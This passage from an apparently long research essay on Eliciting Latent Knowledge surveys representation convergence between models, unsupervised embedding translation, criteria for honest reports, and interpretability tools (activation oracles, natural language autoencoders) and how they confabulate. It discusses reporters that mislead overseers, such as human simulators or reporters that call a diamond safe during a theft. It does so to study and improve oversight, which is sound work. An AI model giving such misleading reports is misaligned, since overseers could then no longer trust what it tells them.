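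In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways, because it compares the whole arrangement of items and also depends on distances. They devised a measure that covers all the items but ignores distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two trees share. This overlap still rose with ability after the correction. When they also required the distances to match, agreement weakened both among neighbours and across the trees.

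Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, that the trees reflect less global structure than they seem to. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those the vision and language trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but how often they matched showed no established trend with size.

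Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the correction. CKA's chance level varies between layers, and the layers where it is highest set the threshold, even if the networks agree best at other layers. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large one has a raw score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20. Their corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.19, so the correction reverses their order. The table shows how strongly CKA rose with size in four families of language models, where 1 means every larger model scored higher.

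| Language models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues used a fixed layer from the middle or end of the network, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

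That seems right, but their explanation is incomplete. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive if they corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best, but it reversed. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also have only three sizes each in this study, too few to establish a trend in either direction. Even the trend in neighbour overlap can depend on whether extreme values are capped. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, it was 0.84 when the researchers capped them first, as Huh and colleagues had done, and −0.92 when they didn't.

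### Broad categories and fine detail

These disputes are about whether agreement grows with size, but how detailed the agreement is matters more for a translator. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62.

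In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the same for both networks because there is only one other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased k, the number of nearest matches compared, in proportion to the size of the collection, the overlap held steady, so the networks seem to share broad categories.

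Shi and colleagues point out that keeping k fixed in a larger collection requires finer agreement, which explains at least part of the fall. But their measurements suggest that this requirement lowers the overlap more for some pairs of models than for others. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly changed.

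Captions leave things out, so the language models may simply have had too little information. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with length but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that ranks all pairs of images by similarity, vision and language models then reached only 51–58% of the agreement that vision models have with each other. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77–85%, which is hard to square with the idea that fine detail is where the networks differ most. (Vision models may also agree less with each other within a category, which would make that percentage easier to reach.)

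Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks could agree about which things are neighbours without agreeing about the distances between them. They suppose that each thing has a few attributes from a long list, and that networks agree about which attributes it has but give them different weights. Things with many attributes in common then end up close together in every good network, although the exact distances vary. They also found that language models and text embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, in a pattern that suggests errors proportional to 1/√f, where f is how often a word appears. By that rule, a word a hundred times rarer has ten times the error. If something similar holds for events, predictors would agree least about rare ones, such as the elaborate thefts that worry the vault's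 owner.

### What overlap implies about translation

Two models can be perfectly translatable even if they disagree about which things are nearest neighbours. Suppose one model describes stones by size and colour, and another uses the same two numbers but multiplies colour by ten. Stone B differs from stone A only by 1 in size, and stone C differs from A only by 0.5 in colour. A's nearest neighbour is C in the first model and B in the second. The models' nearest neighbours overlap poorly, but dividing the second model's colour values by ten gives exactly the first model's description.

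High overlap doesn't guarantee a translation of any particular fact either. Two predictors could agree on which items in a large collection are neighbours, yet both place a vault with a perfect fake right beside one with a real diamond. Overlap is better evidence about how hard a translator would be to find, since a search could use the shared arrangement as a guide.

A more direct test is to connect two networks and see whether the result works. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, with predictors that resemble the one in the vault. Each predictor used recent frames and actions to predict a frozen vision network's representation of the next frame. They used the same predictor design with different vision networks in five simulated environments, including a maze, a block to push and a length of rope.

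During training, predictors that used two other transformer-based vision networks grew more like a reference predictor in most environments, as measured by neighbour overlap, but one that used ResNet, an older design, stayed unlike it. The vision networks already overlapped somewhat with each other, so the predictors might merely have inherited that overlap. However, overlap with the reference predictor usually dropped at the start of training and often recovered later, while the predictors did not generally become more like their own vision networks. This suggests that learning to forecast created some of the agreement.

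Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet result to the predictor's architecture, but the predictor's much weaker performance could also explain the result. It succeeded in 26% of block-pushing trials, compared with 90% for the reference.

They then joined layers of one predictor to layers of another through a small trained adapter. Several of the combined predictors still planned well. Their success is better evidence of translation than overlap is, because the receiving layers have to use what the adapter gives them. But the predictors had the same design and learned the same environments, which is about the easiest case for translation.

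### Translation without a dictionary

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a translator between two models can sometimes be found without any matched examples. Its method, vec2vec, translates text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The method receives one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages, with no information about which embeddings mean the same thing.

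Vec2vec converts both kinds of embedding to and from a common format. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while vec2vec learns to produce translations they can't distinguish. It also learns to recover an embedding after translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between texts. In a test on one pair of models, removing any one of several parts of this training reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

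Jha and colleagues counted a translation as correct if it was closer to the right embedding than to any other in a batch of 8,192. Between 82% and 100% of passages passed this test, depending on the pair of models. Some of the models were built on the same underlying network, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. Untranslated embeddings from models built on different networks matched no better than chance, so the successful translations between those models are evidence that a translator exists and that a search can find it.

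The method was less reliable further from its training data. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%, and was below 25% for half of the 20 translations. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. The method reached 81% accuracy with 50,000 embeddings from one of the two models, but 1% with 10,000.

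The vault's owner has no labelled examples of thefts that nobody understands, so they might try to use vec2vec's method to match the predictor's states to a language model's embeddings of people's written descriptions. The method depends on the two collections having the same distinctive shape. If the embeddings were spread evenly around a circle, every rotation would pass all of vec2vec's tests, but only one would be right. The search could also easily produce a human simulator, because the people who wrote the descriptions were sometimes fooled.

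### From other networks to people

Even perfect agreement among networks would not show whether they share human concepts. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply to networks a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. If a state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light, it might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. Knowing when the state occurs isn't enough to tell which it represents. The same ambiguity remains when two networks have states that occur for exactly the same inputs.

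In the vault example, a feature that is active for both diamonds and perfect fakes could represent "diamond" or "looks like a diamond". Landau and Keren suggest examining what the rest of the network does with a feature, as the interventions on Othello networks did. This might help if the predictor processes diamonds and fakes differently somewhere, but not if its predictions never require the distinction.

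Most of the networks in these comparisons also learned from text and images that people made. People chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions, and some of the agreement between networks may come from those choices. If so, the agreement would support the idea that these networks share human concepts, but it would be weaker evidence about a predictor trained on raw sensor readings.

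Researchers have also compared networks with people. Huh and colleagues cite experiments in which networks' judgements of how similar two images are agreed with people's, though the networks had not been trained to imitate human perception. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. In most of them, researchers gave a person and a model the same material, fitted a linear map from the model's state to the person's brain activity, and measured how well the map predicted that activity. Predictions were usually better with larger models, and López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports convergence between models and brains.

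Two of the studies they describe weaken that conclusion. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size. After they accounted for larger models supplying more numbers to fit with, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words matched brain activity about as well as models trained on billions. If models were steadily approaching the brain's way of representing language, the extra training should have improved the match. A linear map that predicts part of a brain scan also does much less than a translator that can answer a question about a particular event.

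AlphaZero, a chess system, is a better test in one respect, because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Earlier researchers had nevertheless found familiar chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people don't have. They used both the network and the tree of future moves it explores to search for directions in the network's state that corresponded to its plans. They kept a direction only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI system could learn the concept and use it to choose better moves.

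Schut and colleagues then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. The grandmasters tried to find the best moves, studied AlphaZero's choices, and afterwards did better on positions of the same kind. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where play is concentrated, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to prepare to regroup its pieces on the other side. The researchers suspect that people and AlphaZero differ partly because people have fixed ideas about which concepts matter in which positions.

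So a system can have concepts that are unfamiliar to people but that people can still learn. The study included only four grandmasters, though, and they had a large head start because they and AlphaZero already shared the board, the pieces and the rules. The researchers also discarded concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can't learn.

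The grandmasters also learned something new, whereas a reporter has to answer in terms people already use. An owner who learned the predictor's concept for an unfamiliar event in the vault would still have to work out whether the diamond was safe.

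## What an honest report would be in each case

People who say what they believe are honest, but they are truthful only if the belief is correct. Suppose a smudge on the lens in the first frame has led a predictor to place the scratch on the wrong ball in its model. A faithful translator would then name the wrong ball, and its report would be honest but false. A human simulator might name the right one, if a person would have recognised the smudge, but its answer would reveal nothing about the predictor's model. ELK asks for honest reports, but the vault's owner wants true ones, which an honest reporter gives only where the predictor is right.

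Honesty also requires a belief to report, and it isn't obvious what a predictor believes.

### When a predictor counts as knowing something

In the formal statement of ELK, a solution is a system that never gives an answer when it unambiguously "knows" that another answer is better. Christiano and colleagues have no definition of this kind of knowledge, but they list features that together make a strong case for it. Suppose a reporter says that the diamond is safe when a thief has taken it. The case that the system knew better is strong if:

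- the question is unambiguously about something in the world, and the two answers are very different;
- the theft has observable effects, and people roughly understand them;
- the system understands how people talk about thefts, and would answer correctly where people could work out the truth for themselves;
- the theft matters to the system's training loss, so the best forecast would be different without it;
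- some feature of the system's computation reliably tracks thefts, and the system gets a lower loss because of that;
- in this particular case, the same feature has produced a forecast that fits a world with a theft much better than a world without one.

A scratch that never comes back into view doesn't meet the conditions about loss and tracking, because the best forecast is the same whichever ball has it. More generally, if a situation meets every condition on the list, the concept must have a counterpart, because a counterpart is more or less a feature that tracks the fact and improves the forecasts.

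This is a decision about scope rather than a finding about predictors. Christiano and colleagues say that the criteria aren't necessary for knowledge, so failing them doesn't prove that a system is ignorant. But when H(Q|S) is a full bit, as it is for the scratch, the predictor doesn't know the answer in any reasonable sense, and ELK then places no requirement on the reporter. A system could solve ELK and still name one of the balls with complete confidence. Honesty seems to require the answer "even odds" instead, but that requirement has to come from outside ELK, because the criteria cover only facts that the forecasts depend on.

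Even when a state does represent a fact, a reporter can read the wrong representation, because a representation need not be a belief. To predict what people will do, a predictor has to represent what they think, including their mistakes. Suppose a child in the two-ball video is about to point at the ball she thinks has the scratch. A good predictor represents her opinion, and if children in the training videos are usually right, a reporter that reads off that opinion will pass nearly every check. The opinion is real structure in the state, but it is not the predictor's own belief about the scratch. The criteria rule out this reporter in principle, since a feature that follows the child's opinion stops tracking the scratch whenever she is wrong. In practice, applying that test requires examples where the child is wrong and people know it.

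Beliefs may also be spread across a system or left implicit. A forecast might combine the outputs of several parts that sometimes disagree, and a reporter that reads only the part that is usually right will fail when the other parts override it. Other beliefs may not be explicit anywhere in the state, just as a novel can imply that a night has passed between two chapters. A careful reader infers the missing night, but a student who skipped three chapters also infers what must have happened, and may write a convincing essay about it. A reporter has to make some inferences like the careful reader's, and nobody has a general rule for telling those apart from the student's.

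### Answers for the two balls

The table gives an honest and a misleading answer for each kind of case. It changes the two-ball example where the original doesn't fit. Unless the table lists a different question, the owner asks at time 8 whether the ball at position 2 is the scratched one.

| Situation | Honest answer | Misleading answer |
|---|---|---|
| The scratch never reappears, and the reporter reads only the predictor's current state | "The predictor doesn't track the scratch. Without other evidence, the odds are even." | "Yes." |
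| The same, but the reporter also has the first frame | "Yes. I worked this out from the first frame. The predictor didn't." | "Yes, according to the predictor." |
| A machine encrypts the scratched ball's starting side, and the predictor stores the encrypted string | "The stored string settles this, but I can't decrypt it." | "The predictor has no information about this." |
| Two helium nuclei replace the balls, and the owner asks whether the one in the detector came from the left | "On the standard theory, there is no fact about which one it was." | "No." |
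| The owner asks whether the balls set off at the same moment | "Yes, for someone standing beside the track. A fast traveller would disagree." | "Yes." |
| Repairs have replaced most of one ball, and the owner asks whether it is the same ball | "Yes, if gradual repairs don't count. No, if half the material must be original." | "Yes." |
| The scratch will reappear at time 12, and someone has drawn a false one on the other ball, which will rub off by then | "Yes. The mark on the other ball is a drawing." | "No. The scratch is on the other ball." |

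The even odds in the first answer come from the reporter's general knowledge that the scratch is equally likely to be on either ball, not from the predictor. They are still the best odds available. If the penalty for an answer is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the truth, the average penalty is one bit for even odds and 1.74 bits for 90% confidence in either ball.

Lopsided odds can still mislead. If thefts are rare and leave no trace in the predictor's state, "99.9% likely to be safe" may be right on average, but the reporter would give the same figure during a theft. An honest report would also state that the figure is a base rate and that nothing in the predictor's state has changed it. The owner would then know to look for evidence elsewhere.

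"The predictor doesn't track this" is also a strong claim, because absence is hard to prove. After a failed search, a reporter can honestly report only that it didn't find the answer, since the answer may be missing or the search may have failed to find it. In the encrypted example, the reporter can report more because it has information about how the machine works.

Labeling new inference matters because it affects how much the owner should trust the answer. If the reporter in the vault example infers its answer afresh from the raw footage, that answer is only as good as the reporter's own reasoning. Without the label, the owner would trust it as if it came from the predictor.

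When the reporter can't get the answer, it can often do better than abstain. It might give a partial reading with a track record, such as "probably yes, from a method that was right in 80% of the cases people could check". That figure applies only to cases like the ones people checked, and a sophisticated theft may not be like them. The reporter might also answer a narrower question. If it can't decrypt the string, it can still report that the string on the screen now matches the one from the start, so nobody has altered the record.

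Ordinary training would probably discourage most of these honest answers. Labellers choose questions they can answer confidently, so every labelled example has a plain answer, and a reporter that abstains is always penalised. Christiano and colleagues suggest a more forgiving rule that penalises an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. Even under that rule, a reporter would be penalised for answering "the predictor doesn't track this" when the correct answer is yes. Developers would have to add questions for which abstaining is the right response, which would require cases where they know what the state lacks. Artificial examples like the two balls could provide some of those cases.

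### Why the chair looks the same

ARC limits the problem to what it calls narrow elicitation. It wants answers only to questions that already mean something to people and have a right answer that would be unambiguous to someone who understood what had happened. It does not try to settle disputes about definitions or to explain new concepts. Christiano and colleagues test this restriction on several borderline examples.

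Suppose a person asks an AI whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, and the AI's model describes the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. The AI should still say yes, because "the same chair" is how the person explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If someone secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If someone instead replaced it bit by bit during that minute, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but they can agree that this explanation is still false.

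Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside the question of whether a thing is the same and ask why it looks the same. A chair may look the same a minute later because chairs don't change much in a minute, or because somebody replaced it with one chosen to match. Those explanations differ even when the word "same" has no settled meaning.

They treat a strawberry the same way. If an AI assembles one from atoms on a plate, they don't require an answer about whether it is really a strawberry, because no fact determines which arrangements of atoms count. They do want to know how it got there. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The assembled one has no such history. The best explanation in human terms might be that the atoms came together by chance, or that something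 happened which people can't understand.

Miasma is harder because the human concept is mistaken. Suppose people think that bad air causes flu, while the AI models viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner used the guest list to poison all ten, the pattern would look the same, but the AI shouldn't call it miasma. Christiano and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a requirement. They say they would never accept a mistake about miasma as a convincing failure, because the human theory isn't detailed enough to make unambiguous claims.

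Many questions about sameness that otherwise have no answer can be answered if we ask about causes instead. But causes lie in the past, and if no later frame depends on whether someone swapped the chair, the state of the smallest perfect predictor doesn't record why the chair looks the same. By ARC's criteria, the predictor doesn't know about the swap, so a reporter that answers "nothing happened" hasn't failed. A reporter could avoid this by reading what the predictor computed at 7:05, if the system keeps those results.

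### Dangers that people have no words for

ARC thinks there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough for safety. If the world is going well, whether people are alive, healthy and happy shouldn't be a borderline question. If a plan leads to a future where it is borderline, something has already gone wrong, and a planner can reject the plan without settling the question. Wiser people can answer harder questions about what is valuable later. In a rough proposal, a person today judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours and uses that judgment to choose which possible future self to trust. That future self chooses the next one, and so on, until someone is in a position to judge the long-term results.

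Christiano and colleagues themselves raise the objection that some dangers might never show up in human terms. They describe a virus that slowly changes a person's values but has few noticeable effects in the short term, and a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, that leads a viewer to devote their life to making paperclips five years later. The viewer can look back over those years and find nothing wrong. Narrow elicitation wouldn't reveal the scheme, because it doesn't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

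ARC would accept a report that such an event happened by chance, or that something beyond human understanding caused it, and says the difference doesn't matter much. But it seems to matter a good deal for honesty. If the predictor models the marketer's scheme in detail, "by chance" misdescribes that model, while "for a reason you have no concept for" doesn't. On the other hand, nearly everything has causes that people don't understand in detail, so a reporter that flagged all of them would be useless.

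ARC decides whether an answer is acceptable by what people thought the explanation was. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain lead him to say "7" when Alice asks for a random number. Nobody had an explanation beyond randomness, so "randomness" is acceptable. Now suppose a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers capitals, and it makes him say "Paris" when Alice asks for the capital of France. People thought Bob said "Paris" because he knows the capital, so it would be wrong to say that he answered from what he learned at school.

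ARC's reply to subtle manipulation doesn't depend on the reporter noticing it. Such manipulation is rare by default, since somebody has to choose an action carefully to cause it. A viewer persuaded by an advertisement to spend their life on paperclips could have seen any of a thousand other advertisements, and had no reason to prefer one. In nearly all of those futures, the viewer thinks such a life would be a bad outcome. An AI that judged the outcome by the average opinion across futures that looked equally good beforehand would therefore reject it.

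However, averaging can give the wrong result when normal conditions are rare among the possible ones. Suppose most changes to the mixture of gases in the air would slowly drive people mad. Most of the future selves being averaged would then be mad, and the result would reflect their opinions. Christiano and colleagues would add a presumption in favour of conditions like those people are adapted to. The method also needs the predictor to supply answers about choices that nobody made, including choices by hostile agents, and getting those answers may be a separate problem from ELK. They call the idea their best guess and say it needs much more work. If it succeeds, the protection will come from how the AI chooses plans, so its success wouldn't show that honest answers to plain questions are enough by themselves.

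### Teaching people new words

Another response to missing concepts is to add words for them to human language. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat the difference as a communication problem. They propose new words (neologisms) for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A useful word must be general enough to apply in many contexts and specific enough to carry precise information.

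"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" describes a proof of concept in which a "length" neologism controlled how long a language model's responses were and a "diversity" neologism made them more varied. People already had the concepts of length and variety, so these results are better evidence that people can teach a model a new word than that they can learn one from it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are evidence that people can learn from a model, although only four took part.

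A new word could make some reports more honest. Suppose a predictor has a feature for a kind of event in the vault that nobody has named, and engineers call it "glimming". The report "the vault glimmed" is accurate, while any familiar word would distort the event. It doesn't yet help the owner, who wants to know about the diamond. It would help if people had checked 40 earlier glimmings and found the diamond missing after 38. Even then, a glimming arranged by a powerful planner might not resemble those 40. No new word would help with the scratch, because a predictor that has dropped it has no feature to name.

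### Describing internal states in English

Researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's internal state in ordinary English. These systems read activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer, so they are reporters for text predictors. Their behavior gives some idea of what a reporter does when it has nothing to report.

In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models in the same way on a larger mix of tasks. These models, which they called activation oracles, take a target model's activations and a question, and answer in free text. The oracles could recover facts that a target model had learned in training, such as biographical details, even when the target's input didn't mention them.

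Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on harder tasks. In one test, they gave a target model problems, such as one about a swimming pool, either with all the necessary facts or with some left out. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing any information, using activations from 54 neutral stretches of the model's reasoning. The oracle reported missing information in 78% of cases where facts were missing and 59% of cases where none were. When they gave the model the incomplete problem but forced it to produce the same words as in the complete one, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It correctly named the missing fact at most once.

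The 59% involves something like a false presupposition, because the oracle described a gap where there was none. In another test, the oracle had to identify the number a model was about to give as the answer to a sum. It answered "the number 10" both when the true answer was −8,369 and when it was 138. When asked what alternatives a model was considering in a puzzle about ice cubes, it mentioned eggs laid by hens.

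Jakkli and colleagues also ran an oracle without activations on questions about topics that some Chinese models censor. Its answers were at least as good as those it gave with activations, because the oracle came from the same family of models and already contained the facts. This is a very clear case of fluent reports that weren't based on activations, even though many of the answers were true. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations seem to add nothing to what the describing system could get from the target's input text. Answers like these are new inferences that aren't labeled as such.

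*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant reductions in hallucination and vagueness from training the oracle on questions whose answers should be in the activations and can't be worked out by reconstructing nearby words.

An oracle could also attach a confidence to each answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways of doing this with target models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. Asking the question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. In one example, the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, while counting gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

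Agreement among repeated answers therefore looks like a practical basis for abstaining. But every target model in that task had a secret word, so the results don't show how confident an oracle would be about a model with no secret. An oracle that falls back on a stock reply, as with "the number 10", might give perfectly consistent answers. The most accurate method that Torrielli and colleagues tested scores a list of candidate words and always returns one of them, so it needs an extra rule before it can answer "none of these".

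### Descriptions that identify without explaining

A newer method does without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together at Anthropic. One turns an activation h into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance

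‖h − ĥ‖²

so a description scores well if the second model can rebuild the activation from it. The method needs no labelled answers, which makes it attractive for finding things that nobody thought to ask about.

Some of the descriptions pick out features that the model uses. Just before Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description's references to rabbits into references to mice, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's state. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

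The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring words. They warn that the describing model might infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that some of the information in an activation may be impossible to put into words.

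*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. In all four, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. Yet a reader who saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate in Anthropic's own models, so the trend may depend on the model or on how researchers count unsupported claims.

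Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal explains why descriptions can be so informative and so often wrong, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, the nickname "Tiny" can identify a man who is two metres tall.

Two experiments support this argument. Training normally starts from plausible summaries written by Claude. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder that started from deliberately false ones. It accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal version, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One possible reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps a great deal with reconstruction.

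The other experiment, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), tested whether a description supports the true account of an activation more than false ones. It did in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but in only 56–64% of comparisons with fluent false accounts that changed between one and four claims in the true one. Guessing would give 50%. The second kind of comparison matters to the vault's owner, because "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "a fake is on the pedestal" differ by a single claim.

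Researchers can train directly against false claims, within limits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this on autoencoders for a small open model.

A language model judge rewarded claims that the source text confirmed and penalised claims that it contradicted. Using this judge briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The judge also couldn't check claims about what was happening inside the model, only claims about the text.

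Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons a description might omit something useful. The activation may not contain it, the training may not reward mentioning it, or the describing model may not yet have learned to express it. In their test of whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, they suspect the activation doesn't contain the information, because neither better methods nor longer training improved the results. A single description reads much the same whichever reason applies, so they had to infer this from a pattern across many training runs.

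A cleaner test would ask about a fact that researchers know is missing from the state, even though the question has a right answer. For example, researchers could train a describing system on a two-ball predictor whose state no longer records the scratch, ask the system which ball is scratched, and count how often it names a ball.
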